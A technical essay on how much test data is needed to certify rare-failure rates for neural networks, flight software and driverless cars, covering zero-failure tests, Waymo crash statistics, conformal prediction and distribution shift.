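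Machine-learning papers often use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It states that the true error exceeds the measured error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²), which gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²).

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires about 1.5 million samples for a tolerance t of 10⁻³, compared with 3,000 for the zero-failure test. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, it requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, compared with 3 billion. A camera taking ten independent images a second would need nine and a half years to collect enough images for the zero-failure test and almost 5 billion years to collect enough for Hoeffding's bound.

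The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1. It must therefore hold even for a system that fails half the time, whose measured error varies most from one sample to the next. The standard deviation of a measured error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is far smaller when failures are rare, and the exact bound uses this. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, because the binomial distribution does not apply to them. It is unsuitable for counting rare failures, and an estimate of 10¹⁸ samples is due more to the looseness of the inequality than to the difficulty of the test.

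### Why passed tests alone cannot show more

No statistical method can certify a failure probability below p from passed tests alone with fewer than about 3/p tests, at the usual 95% confidence. Suppose a procedure issues this certificate after n passed tests, and the system being tested has a failure probability of exactly p. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the system passes every test and its record is identical to that of a perfect system, so the procedure must certify both or neither. If it certifies both, it is wrong about the imperfect system with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping that probability below δ gives the same formula as the zero-failure test.

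For example, a system that fails once in 100,000 cases has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A manufacturer who claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ from those passes is also relying on something else, such as earlier evidence or knowledge of how the system works. That may be reasonable, but the support for the claim then comes from the extra assumption. The same limit applies to training examples, which is why none of the generalization bounds needed fewer than about 3/p of them.

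### What spoils a test set

These formulas assume that the test results do not influence the system under test. In practice, developers whose network has failed will want to look at the images it got wrong, retrain it and try again. If they reuse the test set, those images have in effect become training data, and getting them right is weak evidence of a low failure probability.

A fresh test set for each attempt solves that problem, but every attempt still gives an inadequate network a new 5% chance of passing. If developers submit 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Kaindl and Kramer propose a loop of this kind, in which developers measure the errors, calculate a bound and return to training with more data until the bound is good enough. They describe it as a heuristic use of statistics and warn that adding selected edge cases can make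 the training data differ from the test data. Dividing δ equally among 20 planned attempts corrects for the repetition, but raises the number of cases needed for each attempt from 3/p to about 6/p.

The counting bound also applies when developers use one test set to choose among several models, with the number of candidates m in place of |H|. A thousand candidates require about 9.9/p cases at 95% confidence. This is practical, but the bound is valid only if the list of candidates does not depend on the test results. If developers study each failure and design the next version around it, they could have ended up with any of a vast number of networks, so m is unknown.

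One remedy is to tell the developers only whether a version passed or failed. As long as every answer is "failed", they learn nothing that could steer the next version towards the test images, so they produce the same sequence of versions as they would have anyway. The correction for the number of attempts then works even if the test set is reused.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) recommends that a separate quality or certification team keep a "certification set" that developers never see. It also recommends that applicants log every change to the data and confirm that no image from the set contributed to the model's development. The paper's illustrative hazard analysis allows a runway detector to miss the runway in 1 of 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 independent approaches without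 a miss. Durand, Dubois and Moss also expect data sets to change over time, as applicants correct labels or remove images from outdated sensors. Making such changes to the certification set after seeing the results would reintroduce the problem of reuse.

Label errors can also make a correct network appear to fail. Suppose annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, and the target is 10⁻⁵. A test set of 300,000 images would contain about 300 wrong labels, so a perfect network would appear to fail about 300 times. The tester can re-examine each disagreement by hand, though this is tedious. At a target of 10⁻⁹, the test set would grow to 3 billion images, with about 3 million disagreements to examine.

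The opposite error, in which the annotator and the network both miss a faint runway, is more dangerous because the test counts it as a pass and re-examining disagreements won't reveal it. If annotators make the same mistake in half of the cases where the network fails, the network's true error rate can be twice the calculated limit. Labels from an independent source, such as the aircraft's recorded position relative to a surveyed runway, would help because they don't depend on what a person can see in the image.

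### Testing life-critical software

Engineers were working with these numbers long before neural networks reached aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program whose failure probability must not exceed 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Such a program runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

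They then examined ways engineers hoped to avoid so much testing. One was to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the drop in the failure rate each time developers find and fix a bug. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the target at ten inputs a second. But bugs become harder to find as they become rarer, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

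Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the program receives inputs rarely. A program with one input a day could meet the same target after about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, but flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also point out that someone must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because a computer can process thousands of images a second, but the tester still has to collect and label that many independent images.

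Their most influential argument is that redundant versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per execution and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is only about 3 × 10⁻¹². But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

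Testing cannot show that versions fail independently at the rates that matter. If each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence would imply a joint failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would most likely still show no joint failure. The same difficulty applies to any monitor meant to catch a network's mistakes. The monitor justifies a looser target for the network only if someone can show that it catches the mistakes this network actually makes, including those caused by conditions that are difficult for both.

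According to the paper, engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and neither option is very appealing. Littlewood similarly finds, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Standards have not fully resolved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

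The argument is strongest at 10⁻⁷ per hour and below. Demonstrating the target for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁵ per hour, takes 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred test units running day and night would complete those hours in about four months, which is expensive but feasible.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars face a weaker target than aircraft systems, because people usually compare them with human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its rates were no higher.

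Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one are enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

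A zero-failure test only shows that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires around 96 deaths. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If the improvement were only 5%, it would need 215 billion.

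*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, but it matters for fleets that are much safer than people. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the RAND formula for showing an improvement gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a record without any deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. A large improvement is still much easier to demonstrate than a small one.

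### What driverless miles show so far

The RAND report concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving before releasing them. Since then, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has collected a large driving record after release. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed analysis and covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. It was written by Waymo researchers and compares the cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places. Injury crashes were 79% less frequent, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction in suspected serious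 injuries at 85%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached similar results with a different method. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

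| Outcome | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers | Enough miles for a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer | Yes |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | 50 million | 68% fewer | Yes |
| Crashes with any injury | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Crashes in which an airbag deploys | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | Yes |
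| Fatal crashes alone | 50 million | None, with about 1.1 expected | No |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the study behind the insurance figures. The police and fatal-crash figures come from Teoh and colleagues, and the rest come from Waymo's continually updated data. The serious-injury result rests on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. But the exact methods are designed for small counts, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

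The evidence on fatal crashes is much weaker. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have a one in three chance of no fatal crashes, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record up to 2024 is very weak evidence that its rate is lower than that of human drivers.

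At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's record would be significantly better than that at 95% confidence only if it had at most one. This is a rough guide, because human rates vary between cities and Waymo's mileage is spread differently across them. Waymo says its miles are still too few for a significant result on deaths alone, and it does not list fatal crashes separately. Coming close to the RAND figure of 275 million miles is therefore not a milestone. That figure assumes no deaths, and its benchmark includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

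Narrowing the crash category also quickly leaves too little data for a precise estimate. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. With the larger mileage, Waymo reports 9 crashes in which cyclists were injured, compared with 65 expected, a statistically significant difference.

The label problem also affects crash counts. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS count, the researchers were confident that 25 were worth reporting to police and classed the other 39 as "maybe". They counted all 64, which works against Waymo. Counting only the 25 would have cut the rate from 1.28 to 0.5 per million miles, a larger change than the statistical uncertainty. The human data are also incomplete because people fail to report many crashes. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this using a national estimate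 that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which may not be accurate for each city.

In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo vehicle, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains only part of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much as crashes with injuries.

For certification, it matters more that the totals combine many software releases. IEC 61508 requires a record of past use to come from exactly the same program, so each release would start again from zero miles. Waymo defends combining releases as normal practice in vehicle safety research, and it is a sensible way to measure the effect of the service as a whole. To decide whether a new release is ready, Waymo relies on a separate safety case.

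At the RAND report's assumed speed of 25 miles per hour, driving 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours. If one unchanged program had driven all of them without failure, the record would support an upper limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour at 95% confidence, nearly three times the target for a hazardous failure condition on an aircraft. Demonstrating the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ per hour at the same speed and confidence would take about 75 billion miles without failure.

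## Conformal prediction and what its coverage guarantee means

A held-out test measures how often a network's answers are wrong. With conformal prediction, the developer chooses the error rate first and then widens the answers until errors are that rare. A network that estimates an aircraft's height above the runway outputs a range of heights instead of a single one, and a network that labels objects outputs a set of labels. The coverage, 1 − α, is the probability that the range or set contains the true answer, and α is the miss rate. A developer could in principle set α equal to any safety target, but the amount of data limits how small α can be in practice.

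In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) traces conformal prediction to 1999 papers by himself and colleagues. Its most common form today, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. The split form needs only a trained network and labelled data that the developers kept out of training.

### From past errors to a prediction set

Suppose a network estimates height from a camera image. After training it, the developers run it on a calibration set of n further images for which they know the true height. Each image gets a score that measures how badly the network did, here the error in metres. The developers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

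k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold. For a new image, the system reports every height that would have a score no larger than the threshold, which is the network's estimate plus or minus that many metres.

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 950.95, so k is 951. If the 951st smallest error is 4 metres, the system reports its estimate plus or minus 4 metres.

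For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The set then contains every label whose probability is high enough, so clear images tend to get one label and ambiguous ones several. Height intervals can also vary in width if the score accounts for the network's uncertainty about each image. The coverage guarantee holds for any score, but a poor one makes the sets needlessly large.

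### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The new image also has a score, although it can't be computed until the true height is known. If the n + 1 images are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 when it is ranked together with the n calibration scores. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen. Whenever it is among the k smallest, it is no larger than the threshold, so the true height is in the reported interval. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

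This argument holds for any network, even one with a billion weights, as long as the developers fix the network and the scoring rule before they look at the calibration set. Unlike a generalization bound, it has no penalty for complexity. It also holds for a network that is bad at its task, but the calibration errors are then large and the intervals wide.

Successive camera frames are not exchangeable. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, avoid this problem by treating a whole run of the system as one case and scoring it by the largest error at any sampled moment. Errors within a run can then depend on one another in any way. For a landing aid, this would give a guarantee per landing, which is closer to the form of an aviation target than a guarantee per image. But each landing would count as only one calibration case, however many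 frames it contains.

### The smallest usable miss rate

With 1,000 calibration cases, the highest finite threshold is the largest of the 1,000 scores. It gives coverage of 1,000/1,001, so the smallest usable α is 1/1,001. For any smaller α, the formula requires the 1,001st smallest score, which doesn't exist. Statisticians then set the threshold to infinity, and the system reports every possible height, a range that always includes the true height but is not useful.

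In general, α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A miss rate of 10⁻³ needs at least 999 calibration cases, 10⁻⁵ needs 99,999, and 10⁻⁹ needs 999,999,999. The landing aid that made 600 decisions per flight had a target of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per decision, which would need about 600 billion calibration cases.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, met this limit in flood forecasting, where regulators also demand very high confidence. They point out that the threshold is already unreliable slightly above the limit, because it depends on one or two extreme scores and can vary greatly between calibration sets. They therefore fit a generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the far upper tails of many distributions, to the largest scores and extend it beyond the data.

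This gives finite intervals for much smaller values of α but loses the original guarantee. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the new method's coverage is only asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the amount of data grows, and only under certain assumptions. It is plausible that the worst river floods continue the pattern of less severe ones, but assuming the same of a neural network's errors seems riskier. A network's height estimates may usually be off by a few metres but, once in a million images, be off by hundreds because the network has mistaken a road for the runway, an error that could not be predicted from the ordinary ones.

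### The guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn

A zero-failure test needs about 3/p cases at 95% confidence, while conformal prediction seems to need only 1/p. The numbers differ because the rank argument gives a coverage probability averaged over both the new case and all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. A manufacturer draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and installs it in every aircraft. The true coverage with that threshold is a fixed number, which may be above or below 1 − α.

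If the cases are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, coverage across calibration sets exactly follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, coverage averages 95%, and in 95% of calibration sets it lies between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

This variation matters much more when the target miss rate is very low. If the threshold is the largest of 1,000 calibration scores, the miss rate averages 1/1,001 across calibration sets, but it exceeds that average in about 37% of them and is above 3 in 1,000 in 5%.

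A short argument shows where these figures come from. Let q be the threshold at which the miss rate would be exactly p. The largest calibration score gives a miss rate above p only if it is smaller than q, which means that all n scores are smaller than q. Each of them is smaller with probability 1 − p, so this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The confidence that the miss rate is at most p is therefore

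1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

exactly as in a zero-failure test. A billion calibration cases give only 63% confidence in a miss rate of 10⁻⁹, and 95% confidence takes 3 billion. Conformal prediction saves no data once the two methods have to meet the same standard.

The match extends to tests with failures. If the developers choose a lower threshold that r of the calibration scores exceed, the confidence is the same as for a held-out test with r failures. The developers fix the number of failures in conformal prediction and the width of the intervals is random, whereas in a held-out test the network is fixed and the number of failures is random. Vovk notes the similarity to the held-out bound and adds that researchers have found that bound surprisingly difficult to beat.

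Choosing a threshold from the data does not increase the amount of data required, even though choosing among a thousand models raised the requirement from 3/p to 9.9/p. This is because thresholds come in a fixed order. Raising the threshold can only reduce the misses, so the choice can go wrong only if the threshold is too low, whereas each of a thousand unrelated models could separately pass by chance.

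Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but its bound is as loose here as it was for held-out tests. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the exact calculation shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 6.2%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.9%.

Scenario optimization, a method used in control engineering, gives a similar guarantee. Engineers draw n random scenarios, such as gusts and loads, and look for the best design that copes with all but r of them, which they choose to discard. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends earlier work by O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos that linked the two fields. The design can fail in a new scenario only if that scenario, had it been in the sample, would have been discarded or would have been one of the few that determined the design. For a convex problem with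 d adjustable quantities, the average probability of failure is therefore at most (r + d)/(n + 1).

A conformal threshold is the simplest such design. It has one adjustable quantity, so d = 1, and setting r = 0 gives 1/(n + 1) again. A controller with ten adjustable quantities would need about ten times as many cases, or 10 billion for an average failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

### An average over easy and hard inputs

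Even with a lucky calibration set, coverage is an average over all the inputs the system receives, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in fog. A system with 99% coverage may produce prediction sets that miss the true value in every one of them, as long as it never misses in clear air.

Vovk's experiment with a spam filter shows a milder case. He set α to 5% and averaged the results over eight random splits of the data. The filter missed the true label for 5.75% of all messages, which is reasonably close to 5%, but the rate was 3.6% for genuine emails and 9.1% for spam.

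A guarantee on average coverage puts some limit on hidden failures. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that at most a share δ of inputs can have coverage below 1 − α/δ. (Here δ is a share of inputs, not the chance of a false guarantee.) With α = 1%, at most 2% of inputs can have coverage below one half. With α = 10⁻⁹, at most one input in a million can have a miss rate above 1 in 1,000. If α were very small, any condition in which the system always fails would therefore have to be rare, but there isn't enough data to achieve such an α.

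Aviation targets are also averages, so marginal coverage is the right form of guarantee for them, provided that fog is as common in operation as it was in the calibration set. But the crew on a foggy approach would also want to know how far to trust the system at that moment, which they can't learn from the average.

### Coverage for every input is impossible

The remedy would be conditional coverage, where the set contains the truth with probability 1 − α for each particular input. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

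A camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so the calibration set contains no other case of the current image. Without further assumptions, similar images provide no evidence about it, because the true height for this image could follow a completely different pattern. A method that guarantees coverage for every image and every possible pattern has to allow for that, so it must include almost every possible answer. Vovk shows that such a method's intervals are infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. In classification, its prediction set includes each label with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the image shows. With 100 labels and 99% coverage, the average set would contain at least 99 of them.

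Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether it would help to weaken the requirement to coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all inputs, including groups nobody has thought of. A crude way to meet this requirement is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a miss rate of αδ. If a group with share δ had a miss rate above α, its misses alone would push the overall rate above αδ. For α = 1% and groups of at least 1%, the overall miss rate has to be 10⁻⁴, which requires 10,000 calibration cases and produces very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

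Developers can get a coverage guarantee for each group if they name the groups in advance. They sort the calibration cases into these groups, such as clear air, rain and fog, and compute a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group. When Vovk used separate thresholds for genuine email and spam, the miss rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

However, each group needs its own calibration cases, and cases from rare conditions are slow to collect. If 1% of approaches are foggy, collecting 1,000 foggy ones takes about 100,000 approaches.

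| Target miss rate | Cases for the average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence in the threshold actually used | Approaches for the average guarantee in fog (1% of approaches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10³ | 3 × 10³ | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

The aircraft must also detect which group it is in, so a fog threshold requires a reliable fog detector. Coverage within the group is still an average, which may hide low coverage in fog at night.

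### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal prediction counts every miss equally, but some errors are worse than others. Conformal risk control extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of the runway outside the box the network draws around it. The system needs a setting that makes its output more cautious, such as the number of pixels added to each side of the box, and the loss must never increase as this setting goes up. The developers choose the lowest setting for which (total calibration loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. The added 1 allows for the new case, which might have the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. Even if the calibration loss is zero, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), so α still cannot be lower than that. An expected loss of 10⁻³ could mean that the box cuts off a thousandth of the runway in every image, or that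 it misses the whole runway in one image in a thousand.

Learn then Test handles settings whose effect is less predictable, or several settings at once. Developers list the candidate settings and use the calibration data to test, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk is above α. They correct for the number of tests so that the probability of accepting any setting that is too risky is at most δ. This amounts to a held-out test with several candidates, and a setting with no errors needs as many cases as it would in that test. Developers can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests beforehand and stopping at the first setting that fails. A setting with no errors then needs only about 3/α cases at 95% confidence.

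### Runway boxes and flight-test alerts

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), from Airbus and several French institutes, applied conformal prediction to a camera-based landing system. A network first draws a box around the runway. Later stages crop the image to this box, find the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the crop may remove corners that the later stages need.

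The researchers trained two small detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and took the data for the conformal experiments from a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images. They scored each side of a predicted box by how far it fell short of the true box. They gave each of the four sides a quarter of the total allowed miss rate, so the guarantee holds for the whole box even if the errors on different sides are related.

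They set α to 0.3, so the enlarged box should contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. In the tests, it did so 73.9% to 77.1% of the time, depending on the detector and how the box was enlarged. Each side moved outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average. This was a large practical improvement, because the original boxes hardly ever contained the whole runway. On a detection score that counts only boxes containing the whole runway, the two detectors' results rose from about 1 out of 100 to between 53 and 57. Their ordinary detection scores fell by at most about 4 points.

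The guarantee allows a miss rate of 30%, which is 300 times the mildest aviation target of 10⁻³, even if that target applied to each image instead of each flight hour. Per flight hour, at ten images a second, the allowed rate is about ten million times the target. Part of the gap comes from the choice of α = 0.3, and Zouzou and colleagues note that users can choose a smaller value and accept larger boxes. But even if all 2,315 test images had been used for calibration, the four-way split would have meant that α could not have gone below 4/2,316, or about 1.7 × 10⁻³.

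The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a box that is one pixel too small counts as a miss but would probably do no harm. On the other hand, the coverage figure is a share of the boxes the network draws, so the guarantee does not apply when the network fails to detect the runway.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes dangerous. In the simulation, a pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact characteristics are unknown. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares that prediction with states from earlier safe and unsafe runs. Conformal prediction sets the alert threshold so that the monitor misses at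 most a chosen share of unsafe runs.

The team built the monitor ten times, each time with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 runs. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit across the range they tried. The monitor raised fewer false alarms than most alternatives, although a simpler rule that applied the 0.5 g limit directly to the predicted acceleration did better. Feldman and colleagues expect their version to be more useful where no such simple limit exists.

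With 50 unsafe runs, the smallest miss rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. This is a share of unsafe runs, so it cannot be compared directly with a target per flight hour. If a manoeuvre became unsafe once in 100,000 hours, a monitor that missed 2% of these events would miss one every 5 million hours on average, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ and about 10,000 unsafe runs. A simulator can produce that many overnight, which makes this the most promising use of conformal prediction for strict targets.

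The guarantee would then hold for simulated aircraft, and for a real one only if it is, in effect, another random draw from the simulator. A quarter of a second is also about how long people take to react to a simple signal, so a pilot would have barely begun to respond when the limit was reached.

### Acting on a prediction set

Coverage places no limit on the size of the prediction set. A program that ignores the camera and reports every possible height 99 times out of 100, and an empty set the other time, has 99% coverage in all weather, but no pilot could use it. A less extreme example is an interval of plus or minus 40 metres, which may well contain the true height but doesn't help a pilot decide when to raise the nose for touchdown. Similarly, a set that contains both "runway clear" and "runway occupied" is always correct but gives no information about whether the runway is clear.

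Advocates reply that a wide set is useful information. Most networks always give an answer, even when they have no basis for one. A conformal system can act when the set is small enough and otherwise hand over to a pilot, a radio beacon or a simpler controller. Conformal prediction works with a network that is already trained, and developers need no model of how the network works or how its errors are distributed. Zouzou and colleagues stress this practical advantage over rival methods, which require changes to training or several networks and offer no guarantee.

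The error rate among the answers the system acts on is not α, however. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work this out for a choice between two labels, where the system acts only on sets with a single label. Sets with both labels are never wrong and empty sets always are, so the error rate among single answers is

(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

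If α is 5%, half the sets have one label and none are empty, then 10% of the single answers are wrong, so a crew that sees only those answers would find them less reliable than the stated 95%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for the error rate among single answers. For a safety target, the share of all cases in which the system acts on a wrong answer may matter more, and that share is still at most α on average.

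Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tested a fallback of this kind in a simulation of one car overtaking another while a third approaches. The ordinary controller ignores the other cars. A learned safety filter estimates the remaining safety margin, and conformal prediction, with 10,000 calibration cases and α = 0.06, lowers that estimate. When the corrected margin reaches zero, a learned backup controller takes over. In 50 trials, the ordinary controller hit a car or left the road 46% of the time. With a group of five filters, the rate was 4%.

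More cautious filters were not always safer. One of the five filters had a much larger correction than the others, so it switched to the backup controller too early and too often. The backup then faced situations unlike those in its training, and when this filter was used alone, the car collided or left the road in 22% of trials. Switching controllers also changes which situations the car encounters, so the cases in operation are no longer exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

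Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they run the complete system from fresh random starting positions and count the failures. This stage is a held-out test expressed in conformal terms, and it needs as much data as any other held-out test. Two failures in 50 runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 12%.

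## When operation differs from the test data

The guarantees from generalization bounds, held-out tests and conformal prediction apply only to inputs from the same distribution as the data used to compute them. An aircraft in service may encounter different weather, airports and lens scratches. Researchers call such a difference in distribution "distribution shift", and none of these guarantees includes a term to account for it.

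### How far a tested failure rate can move

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If fog appears in 1% of test approaches and 5% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.04. A wrong answer from the network is also an event, so

failure probability in operation ≤ failure probability in testing + total variation distance.

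In the worst case, the network fails on exactly the inputs that have become more common, and the increase in failure probability equals the distance. A shift can also make failures rarer, but a developer who doesn't know which inputs cause failures can't count on that.

Suppose a test supports a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without further assumptions, this supports a claim of 10⁻⁹ in operation only if the distance between the test data and operation is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The frequency of every conceivable condition in the test data would have to be within one in two billion of its frequency in operation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar bound, with twice the distance and an extra term for changes in the correct answers. It also points out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary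 distributions.

### A condition missing from the test data

Suppose that one image in a million in operation shows a runway partly covered by drifting sand, that the test data contain no such image, and that the network fails on half of the images with sand. Sand alone then causes failures with probability 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times a target of 10⁻⁹. The network could still pass a test of three billion images without a failure, but the resulting limit of 10⁻⁹ would be correct only for images without sand.

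To have a 95% chance of seeing sand at least once, the developers would need about three million independent images from real operation, by the same formula as for a zero-failure test. Ten images a second would produce that many in 83 hours of flying, but they would not be independent, because sand appears in many consecutive images. If each encounter lasts a minute and fills 600 images, encounters are 600 times rarer than sandy images, and the developers would need 1.8 billion images, or 50,000 hours of flying.

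Many rare conditions are harder to deal with than one. A thousand different conditions, each with a frequency of one in a billion, would cause as many failures as the sand if the network also failed on half of the images showing them. Three million independent images would probably include at least one of these conditions, but correcting the network's failures on one condition would remove only a thousandth of the total. A test would need three billion images to have the same chance of including a particular condition.

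### Counting frames, flights and airports

Even without a shift, the resemblance between successive frames reduces a test's effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. For n frames in groups of m, such as all the frames from one approach, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames from the same group. The table applies this to 1,000 approaches of 600 frames each, with no failures in any of them.

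| Correlation ρ within an approach | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 86,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |

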